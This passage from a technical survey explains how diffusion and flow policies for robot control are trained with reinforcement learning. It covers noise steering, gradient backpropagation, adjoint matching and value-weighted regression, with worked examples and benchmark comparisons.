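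DSRL can only select from actions the frozen policy can already produce. If a policy has collapsed to one mode, as most of the Push-T policies described above had, changing the noise barely changes the action. Within that limit, Wagenmaker and colleagues found DSRL fairly robust to lower-quality training data for the base policy. On the Can task, using a base policy trained on the least skilled operators' data slowed learning at first, but the steered policy soon caught up.

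They also argue that DSRL makes offline learning safe without an extra penalty because every z leads to an action like those in the data, but this claim is too strong. As they note, the policy matches the data only when z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the steering policy can choose unusual values. Even ordinary noise produces some actions that fall in the gaps between modes. If the critic overrates those actions, a steering policy trained to maximise Q will learn to choose the noise that produces them. On ten offline OGBench tasks, DSRL matched or beat the best of eleven other methods on about half and scored zero on two.

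Several groups have since extended the method. *OGPO* (2026) describes a version that draws several noise vectors from the steering policy and keeps the one the critic rates highest, combining noise steering with best-of-N. Zhang, Sun and Xiu (2026), in *Beyond Noise Steering*, argue that the starting noise is good for selecting an overall behaviour but gives little control over fine details. In their dual-latent method, the small policy outputs a second vector. A small network converts this vector into features and adds them to the frozen denoiser's internal activations at every denoising step.

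On Can, this reached about 99% success, compared with about 90% for DSRL. On the easier Lift task, DSRL nearly matched it, so the main benefit was faster learning. With the noise control switched off, the second vector alone raised success on Can from 27% to 52%. The strength of the added features must be chosen carefully, because at the highest setting learning was fastest at first but performance then fluctuated. Changing the activations also has two drawbacks that DSRL avoids: it requires access to the inside of the model, and it can produce actions that no starting noise would give. All the tests were in simulation.

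### How much one number can tell the policy

In all the critic-based methods here, the only information about the distant future is one number per action, the Q-value. An and Zhou argue that this makes a diffusion policy short-sighted, because Q does not describe the states the robot must pass through to reach a distant goal. A diffusion planner generates those states, but it picks actions according to how common they were in the data.

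If Q were exact for the best possible policy, always taking the action with the highest Q would be optimal, however far away the goal was. In practice, the critic has errors, and these can easily hide the small differences in value between actions when the goal is far away. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 only at the goal, a state 500 steps away has a value of about 0.0066, and an action that saves one step raises this by only 1%, or about 0.00007. Picking the best of more samples, or using exact guidance, then only makes the chosen actions follow the critic's errors more closely.

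An and Zhou's method, DPDP, also uses a planner, which proposes the next state to reach. An inverse-dynamics model, which infers the action that links two states, then gives a distribution p_I over suitable actions. DPDP multiplies p_I by p_Q/p_B, where p_Q is a policy trained with a critic and p_B is the cloned policy. This gives more weight to higher-value actions while still favouring those that lead towards the planned state. One version combines the three models at decision time and adds correction steps, because combining their scores at noisy steps is inexact. On D4RL, DPDP improved on its planner throughout. It also beat the critic-trained policy on average in the maze tasks, but remained behind it in the walking and running tasks.

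This supports the objection for long routes, although the maze results do not show that relying on a single value is the cause. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' comparison on OGBench, DSRL scored 40 on the large ant maze and 0 on the giant one. ReBRAC, an offline method with a simple non-diffusion policy, also relies on a single Q-value per action, but it scored 91 and 27. How a method trains its critic and turns the values into a policy can matter more than whether it uses a plan.

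## Training the policy by sending value gradients through the denoising steps

The reparameterisation trick, which Soft Actor-Critic uses to pass the critic's gradient into a Gaussian policy, also works for a diffusion policy. With the random draws fixed, each denoising step is a differentiable function of the noisy action, so the critic's gradient can pass back from the final action to the denoiser's weights. Guidance corrects each action as the robot acts, whereas this training builds the corrections into the denoiser. However, the gradient must pass through all K steps, which many later methods are designed to avoid.

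### Diffusion-QL

Diffusion-QL, the algorithm with which Wang and colleagues solved the four-cluster bandit, adds a value term to the cloning loss:

L(θ) = E‖ε − ε_θ(a^k, s, k)‖² − α E[Q(s, a^0)], with a^0 drawn from the policy

The cloning term still needs only one pass through the denoiser. For the value term, the code starts from pure noise, runs all K steps and evaluates the critic at the action that comes out. One round of training goes as follows:

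1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′).
2. Generate a next action a′ for each s′ with a slowly changing copy of the policy.
3. Compute the target r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)) from slowly changing copies of two critics, and move both critics towards it.
4. Generate a^0 for each s, keep the intermediate results of every denoising step, and update θ with the gradient of L.

A policy that maximises a critic seeks out the actions the critic overrates, and taking the lower of two estimates counteracts this.

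The weight α has to suit the size of the Q-values, which differs between datasets. Wang and colleagues set α = η / E|Q(s,a)|, averaging over the recorded batch and treating the average as a constant. If |Q(s,a)| averages 0.5 on one dataset and 500 on another, η = 1 gives α = 2 and α = 0.002, and the value term is about 1 in size in both cases. η still needs tuning. It was 1 for all the walking and running datasets but ranged from 0.005 to 4.5 on the others.

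With K = 5, Diffusion-QL had the highest average in all four groups of D4RL tasks in 2022:

| Task group | Behaviour cloning | CQL | IQL | Diffusion-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 51.9 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
| AntMaze | 16.7 | 50.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 |
| Adroit (simulated hand) | 32.1 | 31.2 | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| Kitchen | 38.4 | 48.2 | 53.3 | 69.0 |

The baseline scores come from earlier papers. When Lu and colleagues reran Diffusion-QL without its final step, in which the critic picks the best of 50 sampled actions, it did about as well as CQL and IQL on the walking and running tasks. Much of its lead on those tasks may therefore come from using the critic at decision time. In *Flow Q-Learning*, Park, Li and Levine (2025) regard the standard D4RL tasks as saturated, and they and others now rely mainly on the harder OGBench tasks.

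Wang and colleagues also tested whether the diffusion model or the value term explains the result. They took three datasets that mix expert and mediocre recordings, and trained a diffusion policy and a CVAE, the single-pass generator from the bandit experiment, in three ways:

| Policy | Cloning only | BCQ's limited adjustments | Value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | 79.9 | 105.1 | 76.6 |
| Diffusion | 85.9 | 106.0 | 106.9 |

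The choice of policy matters little under BCQ, which allows only small changes to cloned actions. When the policy can follow the critic's gradient freely, the CVAE does worse than plain cloning, mostly because of Walker2d, where it scored 50.5 with a spread of 38 between runs. Training the diffusion policy with the value gradient improves very little on its score under BCQ. Diffusion-QL's 106.9 matches the scores from checkpoints that Wang and colleagues picked by testing them in the environment. With checkpoints picked offline, it averages 106.0 on these datasets, the same as BCQ with a diffusion policy.

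An appendix tests a mixture of bell curves as the policy. With a suitable number of components, the mixture cloned the bandit's clusters well, but under the value term it kept some probability on the worse clusters. With three components, it scored 49, 40 and 67 on the three D4RL datasets, while TD3+BC, the same algorithm with a single-output policy, scored 90, 98 and 110.

### Why long chains are hard to train

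Write J_k for the Jacobian of denoising step k, the matrix that describes how a^(k−1) changes when a^k changes. By the chain rule, the gradient of the value term is

∇_θ Q = Σ_k ∇Q(a^0) · J_1 · J_2 · … · J_(k−1) · ∂a^(k−1)/∂θ

where the last factor is the direct effect of the weights on step k. From the starting noise to the finished action there are K Jacobians. If each one stretches the gradient by a factor of 1.5, the product is 7.6 over 5 steps and about 6 × 10⁸ over 50. If each one shrinks it to 0.7 of its size, the product is 0.17 over 5 steps and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ over 50.

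Real chains are less uniform. When K grows, each step gets smaller and its Jacobian moves closer to the identity, so the product need not grow with K. But if the policy has separate modes, the gradient varies widely with the starting noise, even with few steps. An example is the exact flow policy for the two equally likely actions, +1 and −1, with ten steps. A starting noise of 0 is on the border between the modes, and its ten factors multiply to about 4,500, mostly because the last three are 3.3, 10.5 and 90. Almost everywhere else the product is close to zero, because nearby starting noises all lead to the same action. Fewer than one starting noise in a thousand gives a product above 1, so a batch of 256 states usually yields almost no gradient, and occasionally a single example dominates the batch. If each mode has some width, the gradient inside it is small instead of zero, but the spike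 at the border remains.

Training can make this worse. Li and Levine (2026) point out in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* that the Jacobians come from the network being trained, so any steepness in it compounds along the denoising chain and destabilises the next update.

The computation also grows with K. The code has to store the intermediate results of every pass until the backward pass has used them, so memory grows in proportion to K. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) timed one round of network updates on a simple balancing task. It took 0.95 seconds for a Gaussian policy, while backpropagation through the chain took 9.9 seconds with 16 denoising steps and 72 seconds with 128.

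Denoising chains of moderate length can still train well. Wang and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps on some of the walking and running tasks, and training became faster and steadier with more steps. They chose 5 to save computation.

### Estimating the clean action in one step

Efficient Diffusion Policy (EDP) avoids sending the value gradient through the whole denoising chain. As *CleanDiffuser* (2024) and *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) describe it, the method adds noise to a recorded action, runs the denoiser once, and computes the usual estimate of the clean action, â. The critic evaluates â in place of a^0, so the gradient goes through the denoiser only once, whatever the value of K. EDP also replaces the original sampler with DPM-Solver, which takes fewer steps to generate the complete actions the algorithm still needs, such as those in the critic's target.

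The critic's value at â is a biased estimate because â is an average over the clean actions that could have produced a^k. Suppose the critic's value is a², so that both recorded actions, +1 and −1, are worth 1 and the obstacle at 0 is worth 0. The cloned policy is already optimal, so the true value term would not change it. At ᾱ = 0.2 and a^k = 0.5, the correct â is 0.27, which has a value of only 0.07, and the gradient pushes â towards +1. The denoiser then learns to move towards one mode earlier than it should, which distorts the distribution it had cloned. The error shrinks at low noise, where the average covers a single mode.

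### Values for the intermediate steps

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole chain but send the gradient through only one step of it at a time. Their method, BDPO, treats denoising as a small decision problem inside each of the robot's decisions. The current noisy action plays the part of the state, each denoising step is a move, and the reward Q(s, a^0) comes at the end. Every step also pays a penalty for differing from the same step of the cloned policy. Both steps are Gaussians with equal variance, so their divergence has a simple formula:

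ℓ_k = ‖μ_π(a^k) − μ_ν(a^k)‖² / (2σ_k²)

Here μ_π and μ_ν are the means of the two steps. Summing these penalties gives the divergence between complete denoising paths, which can be computed, unlike the divergence between the final actions. Gao and colleagues prove that penalising paths leads to the same optimal policy as penalising the final actions, π* ∝ ν exp(Q/λ). This is because the cloned and optimal chains reverse the same noising process, so their paths have the same distribution given the final action and add nothing to the divergence.

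A second set of value networks then learns how promising each noisy action is:

V_0(a^0) = Q(s, a^0)

V_k(a^k) = −λℓ_k + E[V_(k−1)(a^(k−1))]

To improve step k, the algorithm runs only that step and differentiates V_(k−1) at its output. For the optimal policy, V_k equals λ log E[exp(Q/λ) | a^k], where the expectation is over the cloned policy's clean actions. The gradient of V_k with respect to a^k, divided by λ, is the exact guidance term that QGPO learns. In the example with two actions, where Q is 1 for +1 and 0 for −1 and λ = 1, V_k is 0.62 for pure noise. It is 0.74 for a noisy action of 0.5 at ᾱ = 0.2. For a noisy action of 0.43 at ᾱ = 0.8, it is 0.99 because the clean action is almost certainly +1.

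On D4RL, BDPO averaged 94.7 on the walking and running tasks and 83.7 on AntMaze, compared with 87.9 and 69.6 for Diffusion-QL. The comparison is rough because the Diffusion-QL scores are copied from its paper, and BDPO uses ten critics instead of two and executes the best of ten samples. A more controlled test on two datasets kept BDPO's critics and replaced only the policy. Gaussian and deterministic policies learned faster but generally finished with lower scores.

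BDPO requires a second ensemble of ten networks, whose errors affect every denoising step. These networks learn from noised versions of recorded actions, although in theory they should learn from the noisy actions that the current policy generates while denoising. Gao and colleagues found the shortcut sufficient but suggest that using the policy's own noisy actions might help further.

### Giving the gradient to a one-step actor

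Flow Q-Learning (FQL), by Park and colleagues, never sends a value gradient into the multi-step policy. It trains a flow policy μ_θ by cloning alone, and beside it a separate network μ_ω that turns the state and the starting noise z into an action in one pass. The one-step network minimises

−Q(s, μ_ω(s,z)) + α‖μ_ω(s,z) − μ_θ(s,z)‖²

The second term is a distillation loss, which trains the network to reproduce the action the flow policy would reach from the same noise. μ_ω generates the actions for both the robot and the critic's targets, so the finished policy is also fast.

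This penalty measures how far actions move, while the divergence in the regularised objective measures how their probabilities change. Park and colleagues show that the penalty bounds the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The two penalties can lead to different policies. Suppose the cloned actions are +1 and −1, equally likely, with the critic (1 + a)/2 and α = 1. The best one-step network adds 0.25 to each action, giving 1.25 and −0.75, still equally likely. At λ = 1, π* leaves both actions where they are and raises the share of +1 to 73%. Moving the actions helps if better ones lie just outside the data, but does harm if the critic is wrong there.

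Park and colleagues compared FQL with several variants built on the same code and networks. On 50 OGBench tasks, FQL's average success rate was 44%. A variant that backpropagated through the flow steps reached 29%, one that picked the best of several cloned actions reached 30%, and one that weighted the cloning loss by advantage reached 16%. ReBRAC, which uses a simple non-diffusion policy, reached 31%. The weight α had to be tuned for each environment, over a range from 3 to 1,000 on OGBench.

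FQL's one-step policy is less flexible than the flow policy because it has to separate the modes in a single pass. Gao and colleagues object that one-step policies cannot cover all the modes of the optimal policy. Training also still runs the full flow to produce the distillation targets, though without differentiating through it. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen, 2025) avoids distillation by training the network to predict the average velocity over the whole path from noise to action, so the policy can generate an action in one step. On D4RL, this policy beat the multi-step Diffusion-QL by a large margin.

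### Adjoint matching

In stochastic control, the adjoint is the gradient of the final cost with respect to each earlier point on a path. Backpropagation through the chain computes it with the Jacobians of the policy in training. Adjoint matching, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues developed for generative models, uses the Jacobians of a fixed reference model instead and turns the result into a regression target. Li and Levine's algorithm, QAM, applies this to a flow policy v_θ and a cloned policy v_β:

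1. Generate an action with a version of the flow that adds noise along the way, and store the noisy actions x_t.
2. Compute g_1 = −∇Q(s,a)/λ at the finished action.
3. Carry g back along the path, one step of size h at a time, with g_(t−h) = g_t + h · Jᵀg_t, where J is the Jacobian of 2v_β − x_t/t, the cloned policy's drift.
4. Train v_θ(x_t, s, t) to match v_β(x_t, s, t) − ((1 − t)/t) · g_t.

Li and Levine justify exchanging the Jacobians by showing that the terms this drops from the full gradient are zero at the optimum. If training converges fully, the policy is therefore exactly π* ∝ ν exp(Q/λ). The gradient still contains a product of Jacobians, which can be large if the cloned policy has sharp modes. But the critic's gradient no longer changes the network that supplies these Jacobians, so a steeper v_θ cannot produce larger gradients that steepen it further.

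The cleanest evidence comes from an ablation on a different set of 50 OGBench tasks. QAM averaged 44, and the same code with the ordinary adjoint, which is equivalent to backpropagation, averaged 35. FQL scored 36 and ReBRAC 40. A second backpropagation method, modelled on Diffusion-QL, scored 11. So backpropagation's performance depends heavily on the objective and the implementation, and Li and Levine conclude that using it may hurt results less than Park and colleagues reported.

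QAM is sensitive to the temperature, and because it relies on the critic's gradient, a poorly behaved critic can make training unstable. QAM also cannot reach a better action just outside the data, because π* gives no probability to actions the behaviour policy never takes. Li and Levine therefore added a small network that adjusts each action within a fixed limit, which raised the average to 46.

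The backward pass in step 3 still takes about as much computation as backpropagation. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, an October 2026 follow-up, replaces that pass with the critic's gradient multiplied by t, and gets its noisy actions by mixing the finished action with fresh noise. This removes the Jacobians, but a factor that depends only on t cannot account for how the cloned policy moves noisy actions towards its modes.

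Thilges and colleagues' method, AMDP, removes the backward pass for online learning, where there is no cloned policy to stay close to. Its reference is pure random motion starting at 0. It then maps the end point into the allowed range with an error function, scaled so that pure noise produces uniformly distributed actions. The optimal policy is again π* ∝ exp(Q/λ). Random motion has no drift that depends on position, so shifting x_t shifts the end point by the same amount, and the gradient reaches every earlier step unchanged. The network only has to match the critic's gradient at the finished action, scaled by 1/λ and the noise strength.

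Write G for Q/λ as a function of the end point before squashing, and n for the noise still to come. The exact correction at a noisy action x is proportional to

∇ log E[exp(G(x + n))] = E[exp(G) ∇G] / E[exp(G)]

The right-hand side is an average of gradients at fully denoised actions, weighted by exp(G). Starting from x, the optimal policy generates those actions in the same proportions, so training it on the gradients at its own samples leaves it unchanged. It is the only fixed point of the update.

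The algorithm can store each action with its gradient and reuse both for many updates. On the balancing task, a round of updates took 0.99 seconds with either 16 or 128 denoising steps. Collecting experience still slowed down, from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, because the policy must run every denoising step to act. Thilges and colleagues tested AMDP in 63 simulated environments. It beat every baseline by a wide margin on HumanoidBench, a suite of whole-body humanoid tasks. On humanoid walking, a Gaussian method, REPPO, did slightly better unless AMDP picked the best of 16 samples. Actors about 300 times larger trained without trouble but didn't improve results much.

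### Entropy in online learning

The maximum-entropy objective that AMDP optimises includes a bonus for randomness, −λ log π(a|s). Soft Actor-Critic computes this bonus from the Gaussian density formula, but a diffusion policy has no closed-form expression for π(a|s).

DACER is an online method that backpropagates through the denoising chain. According to Thilges and colleagues, it estimates the policy's entropy by fitting a mixture of bell curves to sampled actions and computing the mixture's entropy, then uses the result to set the strength of the extra Gaussian noise it adds to actions during exploration. With a single bell curve, an algorithm could greatly overestimate how widely the policy explores. For two clusters at +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true entropy is −0.19 (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative), while the best-fitting bell curve has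 an entropy of 1.42. However, DACER uses its estimate only to set the added noise, which widens an existing cluster but does not encourage the policy to keep a second one.

DIME builds the entropy into the training objective by replacing it with a lower bound. Let q be the noising process, which turns a clean action back into noise. Then

H(π) ≥ E[ log q(a^1, …, a^K | a^0) − log π(a^0, …, a^K | s) ]

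Every factor on the right is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's denoising paths to a^0 and the paths that noising would take away from it. The gap is zero when the denoiser exactly reverses the noising process; otherwise, the bound is lower than the true entropy. Raising the bound therefore raises the minimum entropy the policy can have, and the algorithm does not need extra samples or a choice of mixture size. DIME still backpropagates through the whole chain, and the 72-second update above used its objective.

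AMDP uses the same kind of entropy bound in its critic's targets, which also lets it adjust the temperature automatically. In Thilges and colleagues' tests, AMDP and DIME scored about the same on seven simulated dog and humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite when both learned from stored experience. When they learned only from fresh experience, DIME did badly on humanoid walking. AMDP's score also dropped sharply on that task without its limit on how far each update can move the policy, which suggests that large updates, not the entropy bound, caused DIME's poor result.

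## Training the policy by regression on values and value gradients

The denoising loss used for behavior cloning doesn't require backpropagating through the denoising chain, so several methods keep it and use the critic to modify it. Some give each example a weight that increases with the value of its action. Others use the critic's gradient with respect to the action to shift the action or noise that the denoiser learns to predict.

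### Weighting examples by value

The weighted version of the denoising loss is

L(θ) = E[ exp(Q(s,a^0)/λ) · ‖ε − ε_θ(a^k, s, k)‖² ], with a^0 drawn from ν

The noisy action a^k comes from a^0 by the usual noising formula. Write the average over clean actions as an integral, and the factors that depend on a^0 alone are

ν(a^0|s) · exp(Q(s,a^0)/λ) = Z(s) · π*(a^0|s)

This is the definition of π*, rearranged. The weighted loss on actions from ν therefore equals the ordinary denoising loss on actions from π*, multiplied by Z(s). Since Z(s) does not depend on the action, it does not change the minimizer in any state. A flexible enough denoiser therefore learns what it would have learned from ordinary training on samples from π*, even though no such samples were available.

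In the earlier example with two equally common actions, if +1 has value 1, −1 has value 0 and λ = 1, the weights are e and 1. A noisy action at 0 is equally likely to have come from either, so the weighted average of the clean actions is (e − 1)/(e + 1) = 0.46, compared with 0 without the weights. At ᾱ = 0.2 this raises the score by 0.26, which is the exact guidance term at that point. The weighted denoiser combines the cloned policy with its guidance, so the sampler no longer needs the critic.

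The normalizer Z(s) matters when a network with limited capacity has to compromise between states. Without it, at λ = 0.1, a state near the goal where actions have value 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of an early state where they have value 0.1, yet the robot has to pass through both. One remedy is to exponentiate the advantage instead of Q. Another is to draw several actions for each state and divide each weight by their sum.

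### Where the actions come from

The derivation assumes that a^0 comes from ν, so the reference policy determines which actions the algorithm trains on. QIPO, an offline method, takes them from the dataset, and Gao and colleagues credit it with a proof that this recovers the regularised optimum. During policy training, the critic is evaluated only on recorded actions, so its estimates for unfamiliar ones aren't needed. But a continuous dataset usually holds one action per state, so good and bad actions are compared across neighbouring states, through the network's generalisation.

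*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policy* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced two online methods. One of them, Diffusion Policy Mirror Descent (DPMD), draws a^0 from the current policy, so ν is the policy of the previous round and the weights compound over rounds. For example, if the right grip on the can starts with a probability of 20% and has a value of 0.6, against 0.5 for the alternative, then with a fixed critic and λ = 0.1 its probability would rise to 40% after one round, 65% after two and 97% after five. In DPMD, λ therefore controls how fast the policy changes, not how random the final policy is.

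The maximum-entropy target, π* ∝ exp(Q/λ), is harder because its reference is uniform. Uniform random actions would be valid training examples, but most of them are poor and get almost no weight. Ma and colleagues' other method, Soft Diffusion Actor-Critic (SDAC), and MaxEntDP, which Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025) present in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*, start from the noisy action and work backwards. They can do so because the squared error has a separate minimum at each noisy action. Training may visit noisy actions in any proportions, as long as it covers the whole space. Given a^k, the clean actions that could have produced it follow a bell curve multiplied by exp(Q/λ). In MaxEntDP, one update goes as follows:

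1. Pick a state, a step k and a noisy action a^k.
2. Draw M noise vectors ε_i and compute the clean action that each implies, a_i = (a^k − √(1 − ᾱ_k)·ε_i)/√ᾱ_k.
3. Rate each a_i with the critic and set w_i = exp(Q_i/λ)/Σ_j exp(Q_j/λ).
4. Train ε_θ(a^k, s, k) to match Σ_i w_i ε_i.

Like QGPO, MaxEntDP accepts a bias from dividing by the sum, because the unbiased estimate varies too much when Q varies widely. The procedure works least well at high noise. At ᾱ = 0.2, the candidate clean actions have a standard deviation of 2, while real actions lie between −1 and 1. For a^k = 0, only 38% of candidates fall in that range in one dimension, and the share drops quickly as dimensions are added. MaxEntDP also needs log π(a|s) for the entropy bonus in its critic's targets, and approximates it by numerical integration. On the Gym-MuJoCo tasks, it beat a Gaussian policy trained for the same objective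 and did about as well as other online diffusion methods.

According to *Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning via Q-weighted Variational Policy Optimization* (2024), QVPO builds its training data by sampling several actions per state from the current policy, keeping the one the critic rates highest, and adding actions drawn uniformly at random. These random actions replace an entropy bonus, which is needed because a diffusion policy explores less when it has few denoising steps. QVPO weights the policy's actions by Q itself, with no exponential. If Q is never negative, the weighted loss gives a lower bound on E[Q log π], the objective that policy-gradient methods increase. Real rewards can be negative, so the algorithm replaces negative Q values with a small positive number. QVPO also picks the best of several samples when acting, because a diffusion policy's actions otherwise vary too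 much for efficient learning.

### How few examples count

Suppose the critic rates five actions for one state at 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The table gives each action's share of the total weight under the exponential rule at two temperatures. In the last column, the weight is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the average of 0.6, or zero if it doesn't.

| Q | exp(Q/λ), λ = 1 | exp(Q/λ), λ = 0.1 | Positive part of Q − 0.6 |
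|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29% | 86% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 12% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 1.6% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.03% | 0 |
| Effective sample size | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Weighted average of Q | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally noisy average. At λ = 1 it is nearly five actions, but the resulting policy is barely better than the unweighted average of 0.6. At λ = 0.1 the improvement is large, but the effective sample size is little more than one action, and the gradient has about 3.5 times the variance for the same number of critic evaluations.

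The weights also amplify the critic's mistakes, as *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) warns. Suppose the critic values the fourth action at 1.1 when its true value is 0.4. At λ = 1 that action gets 27% of the weight, which is tolerable. At λ = 0.1 it gets 70%, and the policy learns mainly from a poor action.

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every Q by ten, which has the same effect on the weights as dividing λ by ten. A temperature λ that works for a task can therefore fail if the reward's units change. In online training, the gaps between actions' Q-values also change as the critic learns, so a fixed λ may make the weights too uniform at one stage and too concentrated at another.

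### Other weighting functions

The exponential comes from the choice of penalty. In *GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the KL divergence in the regularised objective gives way to a general family of divergences, and the weight becomes

w(s,a) = g( (Q(s,a) − c(s))/λ )

Here g is an increasing function that depends on the divergence, and c(s) makes the weights average to one in each state. The KL divergence gives an exponential g, which recovers DPMD. The χ² divergence gives a straight line cut off at zero, as in the table's last column, and the paper shows that QVPO is a special case of this form. Other divergences give powers between these two, such as the square. GeMPO draws N actions per state from the current policy, uses them to estimate c(s), and trains with the weighted loss.

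It also replaces a fixed λ with a limit on the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. In the five-action example, this divergence is 0.04 at λ = 1 and 1.15 at λ = 0.1. Unlike λ, the limit does not depend on the units of the reward, but its best value still differed between tasks.

On six Gym-MuJoCo tasks with a million steps of experience, square, exponential and linear weighting averaged 117%, 117% and 113% of Soft Actor-Critic's score. Nearly all of the gain came from Hopper and Swimmer; on the other four tasks, exponential weighting averaged 101%. The 2025 DPMD paper's abstract reported an improvement of more than 120% over Soft Actor-Critic on Humanoid and Ant, but in this comparison exponential weighting scored 5,293 against Soft Actor-Critic's 5,131 on Humanoid and 4,719 against 4,945 on Ant. The most likely explanation is that Soft Actor-Critic performed much better in the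 later comparison. In two running tasks with altered rewards, square weighting did better when the reward rose gently with speed, and linear weighting did better when it rose steeply. Ma and colleagues present this only as a rough guide.

All these rules ignore bad actions or nearly so. GeMPO can also give them negative weights, down to a limit ℓ, so that the denoiser learns to steer away from them. In the two-action example, let +1 have weight 1 and −1 have weight −0.3. At a noisy action of 0, the weighted estimate of the clean action is

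(1 · 1 + (−0.3) · (−1)) / (1 − 0.3) = 1.86

The repulsion has pushed the estimate past +1. But if the noisy action lies close enough to −1 that the probability of +1 is below 23%, the total weight there turns negative. A larger squared error then lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights can make the loss unbounded.

A small negative ℓ helped in tests. In a one-dimensional problem with two reward peaks, a policy that started on the lower peak always stayed there with linear weights, and sometimes did with the square and exponential rules. With ℓ = −0.3, it moved to the higher peak. The benefit was marginal on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The largest effect came from fine-tuning a generator of DNA sequences to raise predicted gene activity, where ℓ = −0.3 raised the score from 6.54 to 7.45 and ℓ = −0.5 lowered it to 5.62.

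*Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* uses only positive advantages as regression weights, with a Huber loss to limit the influence of large errors. It also trains its one-step policy directly with the critic's gradient.

### Two policies with bounded weights

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization*, keep the exponential target but never train with exponential weights. Their method, DIPOLE, rests on an identity. If σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, then e^x = σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)). With A the advantage and ω a number the user chooses, they aim for

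π* ∝ ν · σ(A/λ) · exp(ωA/λ) = [ν σ(A/λ)]^(1+ω) / [ν (1 − σ(A/λ))]^ω

The two brackets are policies in their own right. One is the reference reweighted towards good actions, the other towards bad ones, and the weights in both always lie between 0 and 1. DIPOLE trains a denoiser for each and combines their predictions at every denoising step:

ε = (1 + ω) · ε_good − ω · ε_bad

In the five-action example at λ = 0.1, each denoiser trains with an effective sample size of 3.1, compared with 1.3 for exponential weights. With ω = 1, the target distribution still gives the best action 88% probability. The policy is made greedy during sampling, so the user can change ω without retraining, but sampling requires running two denoisers instead of one.

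The formula closely resembles CFGRL's, which combines a policy conditioned on good actions with an unconditional one. Liang and colleagues improve on CFGRL's derivation, since their target keeps the size of the advantage and gives ω > 1 a meaning. But the combination is correct only for clean actions, a flaw An and Zhou pointed out for products of distributions. If the action +1 has value 1, the action −1 has value 0, and λ = ω = 1, the target puts 82% of its probability on +1. The correct estimate of the clean action from a noisy action of 0 is therefore 0.64. DIPOLE's combined denoiser gives 0.73, which is slightly too greedy.

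DIPOLE's results on ExORL, a benchmark of recordings from agents that explored without a task, depend heavily on best-of-N sampling. The full method averaged 527 over nine tasks. Without best-of-N it averaged 408, barely above CFGRL's 400, and scored below IFQL on all nine tasks. IFQL, which only clones the data with a flow policy and executes the best of several samples, averaged 506. On 30 OGBench tasks, DIPOLE with best-of-N succeeded 55% of the time on average, compared with 51% for FQL.

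Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned a billion-parameter driving model on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic that scores safety, progress and comfort out of 100. Training on the usual training scenes raised the score from 88.3 to 89.7. A second version scored 94.8, but it was trained on the test scenes, without their recorded human trajectories. That score is comparable only with the 89.0 that DPPO, the policy-gradient method, scored under the same conditions.

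### Moving the actions uphill

Weighting can only redistribute probability among actions that some policy has already produced. The critic's gradient can point to better ones nearby. Yang and colleagues used it in DIPO, which they describe as the first algorithm to train a diffusion policy by online reinforcement learning without a model of the environment. Since the denoising loss contains no reward, DIPO improves the data instead. It takes each stored action and moves it a small step uphill,

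a ← a + η∇Q(s,a)

and then trains the policy on the moved actions with the ordinary loss. In a test with four goals placed symmetrically around the starting point, the diffusion policy headed for all four, while Soft Actor-Critic, TD3 and PPO did not capture them evenly. DDiffPG, the algorithm from the maze experiments, uses the same step.

DIPO's policy does not approach π* ∝ exp(Q/λ), because gradient steps move each action toward a nearby peak of Q even if another peak is higher. Suppose the critic has a peak of 0.6 at −1 and a peak of 1 at +1, and the gradient leads 80% of the stored actions to −1. The cloned policy then picks the worse peak 80% of the time, whereas exponential weights at λ = 0.1 would put 93% of the weight on +1. The QVPO paper raises a related objection, that gradient steps limit global exploration and may carry actions away from anything the policy has tried. In Ma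 and colleagues' comparison, DIPO averaged 70% of Soft Actor-Critic's score but did much worse on Ant, scoring 977 against 4,945.

### Regressing the score onto the critic's gradient

Q-score matching (QSM), from Psenka, Escontrela and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Diffusion Model Policy from Rewards via Q-Score Matching*, leaves the stored actions alone and changes the denoiser's target. For a uniform reference, the score of the optimal policy is ∇Q/λ, so the denoiser learns to output

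ε_θ(a^k, s, k) ≈ −√(1 − ᾱ_k) · ∇Q(s,a^k)/λ

Each update differentiates the critic and the denoiser once. Psenka and colleagues justify this update in a continuous-time setting where state and action evolve together. They prove that wherever the policy's drift is not aligned with ∇Q, aligning it raises the value.

Their theory uses the same drift throughout denoising, with no noise levels. A process that follows ∇Q/λ with the right amount of added noise samples from exp(Q/λ) if it runs for long enough. But it moves between modes very slowly, a problem that the noise levels in a diffusion model are meant to fix. As with guidance, ∇Q/λ is the correct score only for clean actions.

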